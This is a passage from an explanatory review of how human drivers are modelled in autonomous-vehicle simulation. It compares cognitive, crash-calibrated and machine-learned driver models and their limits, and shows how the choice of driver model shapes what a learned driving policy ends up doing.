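In one simulation, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard. The driver behind needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 seconds to move her foot. The model thus produces her response time of 1.4 seconds rather than taking it as an input.

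The researchers compared the model with people in three situations. In the first, a car ahead brakes, and across 896 simulations the model's response times closely matched those in a meta-analysis of human braking. In the second, an oncoming car veers into the driver's lane. In a driving simulator in Leeds, 21 or 22 people had faced each of three versions of this situation. Most people steered around the car when it crossed at a steep or slight angle, but most crashed when it came straight at them at a medium angle. The model crashed in 82% of its runs of the medium-angle version, and in 52% when the simulated driver had ten times as many plans to consider. Most of the crashes therefore seem to come from uncertainty about where the other car is going, including the driver's expectation that it will return to its lane. These drivers were looking at the road, and NHTSA would probably classify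 some of their crashes as decision errors.

Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to fit the first two situations, then used the same values for the third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction. The model reproduced much of what people did there too, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used for tuning. But the researchers wrote the relevant traffic norms separately for each situation, and the other vehicle never reacted to the driver. The model also couldn't explain why people steered later in the steep version than in the slight one. Comparing many plans for every driver takes far more computing than an IDM equation, which matters in a simulation with hundreds of background drivers.

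### The Michigan method

To simulate traffic that crashes about as often as real traffic, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan chose a simpler mechanism. They start with a model of normal driving based on recordings. At each time step, each driver also has a small probability p of neglecting one of the six nearest vehicles for a duration t. She may then run into a neglected vehicle ahead of her, change lanes into one beside her, or pull out in front of one on a roundabout.

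*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated error a trigger condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end error may become possible when a driver is within 20 m of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower, which she would hit within four seconds if she didn't respond. Tying errors to risky moments avoids simulating the many lapses that have no consequences.

Nobody knows the true probability of each error, so Liu and colleagues adjust the probabilities until the simulated crashes match police records. They first estimate how much each type of error i contributes to each type of crash k, and call this A(k,i). They then multiply the probability of each error by a factor I(i), and assume that the crashes it causes change in proportion:

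simulated rate of crash type k = Σ A(k,i) × I(i), summed over all errors i.

An optimisation finds the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that minimise the total difference between simulated and recorded rates. The researchers then rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the procedure.

In a made-up example, a simulation includes two driver errors. Failing to notice the car ahead causes 0.8 rear-end crashes and 0.1 sideswipes per million miles, and failing to notice a car alongside causes 0.1 and 0.5. The simulation therefore produces 0.9 rear-end crashes and 0.6 sideswipes per million miles, but the police recorded 1.28 and 0.55. The optimisation makes the first error 1.5 times as likely and the second 0.8 times as likely, which matches both police figures exactly.

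After calibration, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016–2021. Liu and colleagues report that the mix of crash types and locations also closely resembled the records for the city of Ann Arbor. They then used the simulated traffic to test open-source driving software.

### What a matching crash rate leaves open

The method adjusts error probabilities until simulated crashes match recorded ones, so the agreement between 2.93 and 3.00 shows that the adjustment worked, not that the simulation can predict crashes the researchers didn't use. The simulated roads also reproduce Mcity, the university's test track, with six signalised junctions and three roundabouts, while the crash rate is for Michigan.

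Many different kinds of driver could produce the same crash rate. Suppose one simulation has drivers who respond 2.5 seconds late, and another has fewer late drivers but they respond 4 seconds late. The designer tunes both until their crash rates match police records. In each simulation, an autonomous vehicle travels at 30 m/s with one of these late drivers half a second behind it. If the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the follower can respond up to 1.9 seconds late without hitting it, so both simulations produce a crash. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the limit rises to 3.4 seconds, which prevents these crashes in the first simulation but not in the second. A safety test would therefore reward a policy for braking gently only in the first simulation, although both have the right crash rate.

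Choosing between them requires data on the seconds before real crashes, such as how long drivers looked away and how hard they braked. Researchers have some, and *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) uses pre-crash data to generate rear-end crashes. Liu and colleagues compared the rates, types and locations of crashes, but had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights against. They describe realistic human driving over long periods as a significant remaining challenge.

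Neglect is also used to represent other kinds of error. Liu and colleagues cite NHTSA's breakdown, but a driver who sees an autonomous vehicle and misjudges its speed will behave differently from one who doesn't see it. The first may pull out, then hurry or brake when she realises her mistake, while the second doesn't react until the neglect ends. Adjusting the probability of neglect can make up for the missing crashes, but it doesn't reproduce how drivers behave when they make other errors.

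Proportional scaling is also only an approximation. Some crashes happen only when two drivers make mistakes at the same time, such as when one pulls out without looking and the other is too distracted to brake. Doubling the probability of lapses roughly quadruples the number of these crashes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality holds only locally, so they limit each adjustment and repeat the simulation. Repeating the simulation corrects the crash totals but can't show which errors are responsible. If there are more types of error than types of crash, many combinations of scaling factors may fit the records equally well.

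### Adding human limits to car-following models

In *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* (2026), Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues argued that most car-following models assume perfect perception and decisions, and so cannot produce dangerous behaviour. Modellers usually try to fix this by adding delays, errors or workload to an equation, then showing that the result fits some recordings better. The researchers are sceptical of this approach because a model with many adjustable parameters can quite easily achieve a better fit.

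A tougher comparison combined five versions of the IDM, including a new one called the M-IDM, with different forms of perception delay, perception error, anticipation and adaptation to workload, giving 800 models. It fitted every model to each of 109 recordings from the US, Germany and Japan, and counted how often each model was the best or the worst on a recording. Average errors can hide real differences because a model that does well on one driver may do badly on another.

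Among the five basic versions, the M-IDM was the best on 57 recordings and the worst on three, while the original IDM was the best on 10 and the worst on 44. Adding human limits to the M-IDM improved the fit further. Perception errors that vary with workload cut the calibration error by 34% but required ten extra parameters. Anticipating several cars ahead cut it by 20% with only two extra parameters. All four kinds of addition together cut it by 81%. Some of the improvement may be due to overfitting, because the recordings were too short to set part of each aside for testing.

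Punzo and colleagues also tested whether the models could crash. In the first test, the leader braked at 9 m/s² to a standstill, and the researchers rejected any model whose follower never hit the leader under any parameters. In the second, simulated drivers with realistic parameters followed leaders from the recordings. Most of the models had at least one rear-end collision per 1,000 km. This is about 10,000 times the rate on the Italian motorways used for comparison.

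Anticipation should prevent crashes, but adding it made them about ten times more common. The researchers suggest this may be because the formula averages the spacing over several cars ahead. If the car at the front pulls away, the average grows, and the driver acts as though she had more room than she does. A few models that could crash in the first test never did in the second. Their only human feature was adaptation, which lets drivers become more cautious without delaying their reactions or introducing errors.

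The parameters that most affected how well a model fitted ordinary driving also most affected how often it crashed, so improving the fit can make the crash rate less realistic. Punzo and colleagues conclude that modellers should calibrate for a good fit and a realistic crash rate at the same time, and look for the best compromises between them.

The Michigan method largely avoids this conflict because the probability of neglect is separate from the parameters of normal driving, so changing it hardly affects how drivers behave the rest of the time. The drawback is that the timing of a driver's mistakes does not depend on her normal behaviour, such as her workload or how closely she watches the car ahead. An autonomous vehicle among real drivers might detect a car drifting in its lane and keep its distance, but a driver in the Michigan simulation may give no such warning before a mistake.

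## How do machine-learned models represent human drivers?

A machine-learned driver model replaces the equations with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on hundreds of thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network drives like the people in a set of recordings or earns a high reward in a simulator, and some methods combine the two. The modeller does not set a time gap or a probability of neglect directly.

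### Copying recorded drivers

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Researchers cut recordings into pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that the person took in it, and choose the network's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i),

where π_θ(s_i) is the network's action in situation i, N is the number of pairs, and ℓ measures how far that action is from the person's.

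A network can do well on this measure and still drive badly. Suppose a cloned driver follows another car at 25 m/s with a 30 m gap, and drives 0.2 m/s too fast. In tests on the recordings this hardly matters, because each prediction starts from the person's actual position. In closed-loop simulation the cloned driver continues from its own position, and after 50 seconds the gap is 20 m. If nobody in the recordings followed that closely at that speed, the network has no examples of how to widen the gap, so its next errors are likely to be larger and take it further from its training data. Rahmani and colleagues call this mismatch between training and driving covariate shift.

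The effect can be severe. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, used behavioural cloning to copy three groups of motorway drivers, then tested the clones on unseen parts of the recordings. Only 26–35% reached the end of the road section, and most of the others drove off the road. One remedy is to let the network drive, ask an expert for the right action in each situation it gets into, and add the answers to the training data. This works, but it needs an expert who can answer repeatedly.

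### Predicting the next half second

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) based their model, SMART, on language models, which predict the next word of a text. They cut recorded paths into half-second pieces and grouped similar pieces to form a vocabulary of movements, or tokens. At 25 m/s, one token might represent a car moving 12.5 m straight ahead, and another a car moving 12 m while turning slightly to the left.

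For each vehicle, the network takes in the nearby road and the recent tokens of that vehicle and its neighbours, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Training raises the probability of the token that matches what the driver did next. In simulation, the computer draws one token per vehicle from these probabilities, moves all the vehicles, and repeats.

Wu and colleagues also trained the network to recover from its own mistakes. When they translated a recording into tokens, they sometimes replaced the best match with a slightly wrong one, then chose the next token from that wrong position. Later versions add a second stage of training in closed loop because the first stage, according to *MDG* (2025), is still behaviour cloning. The main alternative to SMART is a diffusion model such as VBD, which starts from random paths for all the vehicles and removes the noise in several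 passes.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of SMART in which each car completes its half-second token before the network chooses again. As a result, a SMART driver responds up to half a second late when the car ahead brakes, however attentive the person it imitates.

### Variety without meaning

SMART's drivers differ because the computer draws their tokens at random. If the network gives a car at a junction a 60% chance of going straight on and a 40% chance of turning, repeated runs of the same scene will include both. Lasting differences between drivers come only from the recent movements in the network's input. A car that has been tailgating will probably go on tailgating, but the network has no variable for tiredness or impatience that a designer could set to make, for example, one driver in ten tired.

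Sampling also makes long lapses rare. Suppose a simulated driver is behind a braking car, and the network gives a total probability of 5% to the tokens that keep its speed constant. A two-second lapse takes four of these half-second tokens in a row, which happens about once in 160,000 times if the draws are independent. A real driver who has missed the brake lights for half a second because she is reading a message will very likely miss them for another half second. The network could learn this pattern, since its input includes its own earlier tokens, but only from recordings of drivers who had such lapses.

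Public recordings contain very few crashes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that SMART's largest training set amounts to about seven months of driving. At a steady 30 mph (48 km/h), that would be about 150,000 miles, a distance over which Michigan drivers average less than half a crash.

Newer models let a designer control how individual cars behave. *ECoSim* (2026) accepts text, sketches or numerical codes. To produce rare behaviour, it transfers these inputs from a driver in one scene to a driver in a similar one. The designer can request a late reaction, but still has to decide which drivers react late, when, and how often.

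### What the realism score compares

Researchers usually compare these models on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realistic drivers as those whose behaviour has the same distribution as real driving. Each recorded scene shows only one of the many things that could have happened, so entrants receive one second of a scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The score depends on how probable the recorded future is, as estimated from the 32 simulated ones.

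For example, if a real car was travelling at 12 m/s at some moment and 8 of the 32 simulated versions were in the same speed range, the likelihood is 0.25. The organisers average the logarithms of these values over time, so a likelihood of 0.6 for half the scene and 0.15 for the other half gives an overall likelihood of 0.3. They repeat this for each measure. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version has ten, covering speed and acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The realism score is a weighted average of the ten.

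When Montali and colleagues submitted the recorded future 32 times, it scored 0.722 rather than 1. They treat this score as a practical ceiling for the 2023 version of the metric. The best entry scored 0.645 and random movement scored 0.155. The metric's definition has changed since then, so scores from different years are not comparable.

Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025* lists 0.7858 as the best score on the 2025 version, achieved by SMART-R1, a September 2025 model descended from SMART. Entries from January 2026 come within 0.001 of it. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. The leading models may be near the limit of what the score can distinguish, since recordings scored about 0.80 on the 2024 version in tests by Distelzweig and colleagues.

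### Why the score says little about rare errors

At Michigan's rate of three crashes per million miles, a car travelling at 30 mph crashes in about one eight-second scene in five million. Even with ten moving cars in each of its 44,920 scenes, the challenge's test set would probably contain no crash, so a model whose drivers never crash would not be penalised. If the simulated drivers crashed ten times as often as real ones, about 29 of the 1.4 million simulated runs would include a crash. Each of those runs would lower one car's collision likelihood in one scene from 1 to 31/32. Together they would change the overall score by roughly a millionth, while the top two entries on Wizwand's list differ by 0.0006.

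Some entrants in 2023 searched for simulated futures without collisions or discarded those that contained one. Montali and colleagues describe this as "trimming the tail of the distribution", because real traffic includes distracted drivers and a poor autonomous vehicle should collide with some of them in simulation. Discarding futures could also remove crashes that the autonomous vehicle caused and so make it look safer than it is. Montali and colleagues suggest adding more close calls and collisions to the data.

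The score also covers only selected road users, mainly those with a long enough recording. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds counts of abnormal events among all moving road users. These counts would reveal a model whose cars often behave absurdly, but checking that the simulated cars make mistakes as rarely as people do would still take far more scenes.

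### Drivers made by self-play

Self-play needs no recordings of how people behave. One network controls every vehicle in the simulation, so the traffic improves as the network does. Cornelisse and colleagues trained such a network on maps and starting positions from Waymo's recordings. It earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training took 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

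The model trained with reinforcement learning drove competently but too fast. It finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for a version that the researchers kept close to human behaviour. It was typically 13.3 m from the human driver's position along the road but only 2.4 m to the side, so it took roughly the same route at a very different pace. Reinforcement learning encourages fast driving because later rewards count for less. If each tenth of a second multiplies the reward by 0.99, one point for arriving is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds. People want to arrive on time but don't usually try to arrive as early as possible.

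Self-play drivers can also settle on habits that work only among themselves. For example, drivers who all learned to keep left would be safe with one another but dangerous on American roads, where people drive on the right.

### One network, many styles

Reward conditioning produces varied drivers from a single network. The technique comes from GigaFlow, a self-play system published in 2025. In Distelzweig and colleagues' version, every car draws ten random numbers at the start of each training run. These include the penalties for collisions and uncomfortable driving, a speed limit, and the time to collision below which the car starts to lose points. The network receives each car's numbers along with that car's view of the road, so it can learn a different way of driving for each combination. After training, the designer sets the numbers to obtain a particular driver.

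The merge from the first section shows why this works. Pushing into the gap earned 3 points, and one time in 200 it led to a collision. The average loss from collisions is the collision penalty divided by 200, so pushing in is worthwhile on average if the penalty is below 600 points. The same network therefore learns to push in for a car that draws a penalty of 100 and to wait for one that draws 1,000.

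Distelzweig and colleagues defined aggressive, normal and cautious drivers in this way and put each among IDM traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes. The aggressive driver collided most often, and the other two equally rarely. They then changed the normal driver's settings one at a time:

| Change to the normal driver | Effect |
|---|---|
| Speed limit halved, from 20 to 10 m/s | 2.2 m/s slower on average |
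| Collision penalty cut to a tenth | at-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.9% |
| No penalty for a short time to collision | at-fault collisions rise to 4.8%, and the car goes 0.7 m/s faster |
| No penalty for discomfort | uncomfortable moments rise from 0.6 to 5.1 per trip |
| Penalty for poor lane alignment cut to a fiftieth | almost none |

These differences between drivers are lasting and, unlike SMART's random draws, have readable names. But the drivers differ only in what they want, and all of them perceive equally well. At every step the network receives the positions of the 31 nearest road users, including any that a real driver could not see. A careless driver in this simulation therefore knows where those road users are but is penalised less for hitting them. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised the collision rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which suggests that most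 of the normal driver's collisions come from the network's limited skill or the difficulty of the scenes.

### Staying close to human recordings

Data-regularised self-play keeps the trial and error but adds a penalty for driving unlike people. Cornelisse and colleagues first cloned a driver, called the anchor, from a small amount of human driving. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play to minimise

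L = L_RL + λ · D(τ‖π), with D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · log[τ(a)/π(a)],

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, τ(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a, π(a) is the new policy's probability for the same action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training procedure averages D over the situations that the new policy gets into, so the anchor's influence extends beyond the recorded ones.

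Half an hour of human driving was enough to make a clear difference. The researchers put each policy in control of one car, while all the other road users followed their recorded paths:

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Data-regularised self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

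More human data did not raise the realism score further. The regularised policy's remaining collisions were also milder, with 2% of its at-fault collisions changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone. In the 200 hardest scenes, its at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Because recorded cars cannot react, these figures measure how well a policy fits in with recorded human driving and cannot show how people would respond to it.

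The method makes good driving partners but is much less suited to reproducing mistakes. If the anchor brakes 20% of the time in some situation and the new policy only 1% of the time, D is 0.43. If the anchor does something careless 0.1% of the time and the new policy 0.001% of the time, D is 0.004. The penalty therefore preserves common human habits but does very little to stop reinforcement learning from removing a rare lapse that leads to collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their policies drove much better than their anchors, which is desirable when building an autonomous vehicle.

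### A reward for each style

HAD-Gen, by Wang and colleagues, uses drone recordings of a motorway to infer what different drivers seem to want. The researchers measured the share of time each car spent at low, medium and high risk, based on its time gap to the car ahead and its closing speed divided by the distance between them. A clustering algorithm then grouped the drivers into 7,776 normal, 2,297 cautious and 7 aggressive ones.

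For each group, Wang and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward, which is a weighted sum of ten features such as speed, acceleration, time gap and distance from the lane centre. From each recorded starting point, a program generates other paths the driver could have taken. The model assumes that people choose a path with probability proportional to e^R, where R is its reward. Given three paths with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a driver would take the first 67% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the paths people actually took as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues then trained one policy per group by reinforcement learning, with all the cars learning together.

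| Simulated driver | Reached the end of the road | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Cautious | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Aggressive | 77% | 10% | 14% |

When the driver types were mixed to match the recordings, the simulated distances and time gaps were close to the real ones. However, the most common speed was about 40 m/s instead of 35, although all three recovered rewards penalise speed. The aggressive driver model was based on seven cars, too few to say much about aggressive drivers in general. Wang and colleagues noted that their data lacked near misses and collisions.

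Inverse reinforcement learning has a deeper problem with mistakes, because it assumes that people do roughly what they want. If a driver looks at her phone and drifts up to the car in front, the algorithm can only treat the short gap as her preference. A simulated driver based on her will then follow closely on purpose while paying full attention. As Rahmani and colleagues point out, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so matching a driver's behaviour well does not prove that the recovered reward is the real one.

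### Distorting what a driver perceives

*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* introduces HDSim, which models human drivers' imperfections as errors in perception. A trained driving network controls each background car from a top-down picture of the scene, and HDSim alters the picture before the network receives it. The altered picture shows an aggressive driver other cars further away than they are, and may show a drunk driver straight lane markings as curved.

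A language model turns a description of the driver into these distortions by writing short programs from a set of 16 editing functions. The distortions come in three layers. Personality stays the same for the whole drive, physiological states such as fatigue or drunkenness change every 2,000 steps, and distraction occurs at random moments. These layers correspond roughly to lasting differences between drivers, slow changes within a driver and momentary errors. The other learned models mix the three together.

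Autonomous systems drove worse among background drivers of this kind. The driving score of one system, InterFuser, fell by 55% when all 30 background cars had aggressive drivers and by 35% when all had distracted drivers.

To check HDSim's driving styles, five people labelled 3,901 real recorded paths as aggressive, cautious, fatigued or distracted, and the researchers trained classifiers on the labels. They measured how reliably the classifiers recognised HDSim's drivers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls with both missed and false identifications. The score was 98% for aggressive and cautious drivers, 73% for fatigued drivers and 45% for distracted drivers. ProSim, an earlier model that follows written instructions, scored 0% for distraction. The labels are a weak standard, because a car's path does not show where its driver was looking.

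The researchers also matched three simulated crashes to real cases in NHTSA's files, one each for aggression, fatigue and distraction. This shows that such crashes happen, but not how often.

### Can a learned driver make a human mistake?

A driver model used in safety tests has to reproduce the mistakes human drivers make, as often and for the same reasons. The table compares the learned models with the rule-based and cognitive ones on these points.

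| Model | Produces mistakes? | At the right rate? | For the right reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving plus neglect (the Michigan method) | yes | yes, after tuning to police records | only for lapses |
| Cognitive models | yes | in a few staged situations | yes, if the theory is right |
| SMART and similar models | yes, mostly a network's own | no, far too many | no |
| Reward-conditioned self-play | risky choices, no lapses | no | for risk-taking only |
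| Data-regularised self-play | few, and training removes them | no | no |
| HAD-Gen | yes | no, far too many | no, it treats errors as preferences |
| HDSim | yes | not measured | by design, with weak evidence for distraction |

Learned drivers crash too often and make too few of the errors people make. SMART collided in 6.1% of nine-second scenes when it controlled every vehicle in tests by Cornelisse and colleagues. At Michigan's crash rate, a car at 30 mph would collide in about one such scene in 4.4 million. The test scenes, which come from Waymo, are busier than ordinary driving, but not by enough to explain the gap. A SMART driver can crash because it has drifted into an unfamiliar situation, or because two cars sample tokens that take them into the same space at once. An autonomous vehicle trained among such drivers learns to guard against errors that people don't make. Data-regularised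 self-play cut the collision rate to 0.2% or less, but even a test with no collisions in 10,000 scenes would be consistent with a crash rate a thousand times Michigan's.

The argument for learned models rests on the parts of driving other than mistakes. Montali and colleagues note that replayed cars are too aggressive, because they never give way, and that IDM cars are too accommodating. A learned driver can fall in between, and the same network can handle junctions, roundabouts and merges without hand-written rules, whereas the active-inference model needed a new set of traffic norms for each situation. The shortage of mistakes may also be specific to public data. At Michigan's crash rate, human drivers would have about 800 crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven, and those cars also record the traffic around them. A company with such a fleet could train on far more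 near misses than academic researchers have.

Cognitive modellers object that more recordings of movement would still not reveal why drivers act as they do. Until the car ahead brakes, an attentive driver and a distracted one may drive identically. A network trained on both would give every driver a small chance of reacting late, when in reality a few drivers have a large chance. Others reply that distraction does affect movement, for example by making drivers drift within the lane, and that a network with enough examples could learn that drifting and late braking go together without any label for distraction. This might work in situations like those in the data, but it is less convincing when an autonomous vehicle does something that no recorded car did, because the network then has to extrapolate.

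The Michigan simulation and HDSim combine the two approaches by adding lapses to a separate model of normal driving. The designer can change how often drivers lapse without retraining that model, but the lapse rate has to come from crash records or studies of where drivers look.

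## How does the driver model change what an autonomous vehicle learns?

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that gets the highest reward among the simulated drivers. If those drivers have a habit that real people lack, the policy will come to rely on it, because nothing in training distinguishes the model's quirks from real human behaviour.

### The best response to a simulated driver

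Take the merge from the first section again, with simpler numbers: pushing in gains 1 point, waiting gains nothing and a crash costs 1,000. If the driver behind fails to make room with probability p, and a crash always follows, pushing in earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p.

This is positive as long as p is below about 1 in 1,000.

| Simulated driver behind | Average for pushing in | What the policy learns |
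|---|---|---|
| Always makes room | +1 | push in |
| Fails to notice 1 time in 2,000 | +0.5 | push in |
| Fails to notice 1 time in 1,000 | about 0 | either |
| Fails to notice 1 time in 200 | about −4 | wait |
| Log replay of a car that kept its speed | −1,000 | wait |

A higher penalty for crashes makes a policy more cautious only if the policy sometimes crashes in training. If the other drivers always make room, it never crashes, so raising the penalty has no effect.

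When lapses are rare, the policy also needs many merges to learn whether to push in. With one lapse in 2,000 merges, pushing in earns 0.5 points on average, but each attempt scores either +1 or −1,000. It takes about 8,000 attempts to distinguish that average from zero with reasonable confidence.

Besides learning to push in, a policy trained among IDM drivers with no limit on braking learns that it is safe to pull out 5 m ahead of a much faster car. SUMO's cap on braking prevents this, but its simulated drivers still start braking at once, so the policy learns to leave no room for a late reaction. In self-play, the policy learns to rely on other drivers having the same habits as itself.

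A vehicle can also learn quirks from recordings. *SimNet* (2021) describes a machine-learned planner that would not set off at a junction while the cars around it stood still, apparently because it had learned to treat their movement as the signal to go. Log replay hid the fault because those cars always moved off as they had in the recording. When the researchers replaced them with drivers that reacted to the vehicle, the other cars stayed still and the vehicle kept waiting.

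### Learning to tell drivers apart

Suppose that drivers still miss the merging vehicle one time in 200 overall, but that one driver in ten is distracted and misses it one time in 20, while the other nine always notice it. A policy that treats all drivers alike waits every time and scores zero. A policy that can recognise the distracted drivers, perhaps because their cars drift in the lane, waits for them and pushes in ahead of the rest, which scores 0.9 points on average. Its average score stays above zero if it recognises nine in ten distracted drivers, but not if it recognises only eight.

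If every simulated driver is equally likely to have a lapse, watching a car before merging doesn't help predict whether its driver will lapse. Training then doesn't reward the policy for taking a driver's past behaviour into account, so the policy won't have learned to do this when it encounters real drivers, who differ in how likely they are to lapse.

In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) tried to measure how much an autonomous vehicle benefits from inferring how other drivers differ. In their simulation, the vehicle had to move quickly from the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway to the leftmost without making anyone brake hard. The other cars followed the IDM and MOBIL, with parameters that varied between drivers. A planner that knew each driver's true parameters, which no real vehicle could, did significantly better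 than one that assumed every driver was "normal".

Planners that estimated the parameters nearly closed this gap. They kept a set of guesses about each driver's parameters, predicted the car's next speed from each guess, and gave more weight to the guesses that predicted it best. This worked best when a single number for aggressiveness set all of a driver's parameters, because the driver's speed then indicated how they would treat a merging car. Drawing each parameter independently removes such clues. The simulation ruled out crashes, so the only benefits were faster lane changes and less hard braking.

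Merging planners also benefit from estimating what each driver is like. The planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) estimates how cooperative the driver behind is and does about as well as a planner given the true level. The one in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) lets a driver it identifies as aggressive pass, then merges behind.

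Varied drivers are necessary for learning this, but they may not be enough. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) used reinforcement learning to train policies for a left turn through traffic. The ordinary policy had difficulty learning to infer other drivers' traits and intentions as a by-product of learning to turn, so the paper made this inference an explicit part of the system.

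All these simulated drivers keep the same driving style throughout. Real drivers vary a lot even within one drive, so a few seconds of observation predicts their behaviour less reliably than these studies assume.

### Learning among drivers who cannot react

A policy trained with log replay learns nearly the opposite of one trained with the IDM. The recorded drivers never make room for the autonomous vehicle, so pushing into a gap that is slightly too short always ends in a crash, and the policy learns to use only the gaps already in the recording.

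Some researchers deliberately train in recorded traffic, even though it does not react to the vehicle. *DriveMLP* (2026) does so because its reward compares the vehicle, step by step, with the path that the human driver took in the recording. If the other cars reacted to the vehicle, that path might no longer make sense, since the gap that the human used might have closed. As a result, the policy has no chance to learn that other drivers sometimes give way.

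Learned background drivers can react to an autonomous vehicle, but may react badly. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested them around a vehicle that departed from its recorded path, and they hit it much less often than replayed cars did. But the models that matched the recordings best were not always the best at reacting. CATK, a version of SMART with extra closed-loop training, was more realistic than SMART but reacted slightly worse. Several models that almost never hit the vehicle while it kept to its recorded path hit it far more often once it left. A policy trained among such drivers would have an incentive to stay on the recorded path, even where leaving it would be safe because a real driver would brake.

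### Smoothing traffic on a ring road

The clearest experiments on driver models and learned driving come from traffic control, where researchers use a few autonomous vehicles to prevent jams. Much of the early work used a ring road, a single-lane circle with 22 cars, where IDM drivers with a little random noise soon produce a stop-and-go wave. Cathy Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one car to eliminate the wave. It observed only its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds.

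Another test road narrows from eight lanes to four and then to two. Once too many cars arrive, fewer get through than the road could otherwise carry. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues trained autonomous vehicles for this bottleneck and also gave them the traffic density on whole sections of road.

Poudel and Li (2023) reran this work in *Beyond Simulated Drivers*. With 22 IDM drivers, the traffic on the ring never settled, and the average speed was 3.6 m/s. One car with the learned policy steadied the traffic in 74 seconds and raised the average speed to 5.3 m/s. FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that keeps the car slightly below the average speed to open a gap ahead, took 108 seconds and reached nearly the same speed.

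The human drivers in these simulations accelerated and braked much more gently than real drivers. Poudel and Li compared them with 172,000 accelerations of cars following other cars in the I-24 MOTION recordings. Of the IDM's accelerations, 97% were within 1 m/s² of zero, compared with 37% of the real ones.

This affects how much space a policy learns to leave. On the ring, cars travel at about 5 m/s with roughly 7 m between them. If the car ahead brakes at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds, it ends up 1 m behind where it would have been, and the car behind can handle that without braking. If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it stops within the two seconds and ends up almost 6 m behind where it would have been. If a policy trains only with the first kind of driver, nothing in its training teaches it to keep a gap long enough for the second.

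### Adding recorded accelerations

In *Beyond Simulated Drivers*, the autonomous vehicles first steadied the traffic. For the next six minutes, the human-driven cars accelerated and braked at rates sampled from the I-24 data. These accelerations were not part of any policy's training.

On the ring, a single autonomous vehicle usually still helped. In the bottleneck, where one vehicle in ten was autonomous, the hand-written controllers made things worse. The worst-placed autonomous vehicle would have had to brake at 6.3 to 6.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, compared with 5.4 m/s² when every car followed the IDM. With the earlier learned policy, the figure was 5.3 m/s², about the same as in all-IDM traffic. Poudel and Li's own policy, which leaves a longer gap and uses a neural network to forecast congestion one second ahead, reduced it to 4.3 m/s².

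Poudel, Li and Li (2024), in *CARL*, repeated the ring experiment but generated the accelerations differently. In their comparison, the I-24 accelerations reached 3 m/s² in either direction, while the IDM's mostly stayed within 0.5 m/s². The table shows the average speed on the ring with one autonomous vehicle, before and during the disturbances.

| Policy | IDM drivers | IDM drivers plus disturbances |
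|---|---|---|
| Earlier learned policy | 4.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| CARL, trained for efficiency | 4.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| CARL, trained for safety | 3.2 m/s | 3.1 m/s |

The earlier policy was the fastest of the three with IDM drivers alone. When the disturbances were added, it lost about a third of its speed and fell well behind CARL's efficiency policy. A researcher who tested only with the IDM would therefore have picked the wrong policy.

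The earlier policy did much worse when more vehicles used it. With the disturbances, all-IDM traffic carried 988 vehicles an hour. One vehicle using the earlier policy raised this to 1,048, but when 40% of the vehicles used it, flow fell to 456, compared with 1,430 for CARL at the same share. The human accelerations may not be the only cause of the drop, because at higher shares the autonomous vehicles drove one behind another in a platoon. The study reports no result for such platoons without the disturbances.

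Coping better with human drivers also cannot account for all of CARL's advantage. Its vehicles observe every car within 55 m, while the earlier policy observes only the one ahead. In the Human Driver Model, looking several cars ahead makes traffic steadier even when the drivers stay the same.

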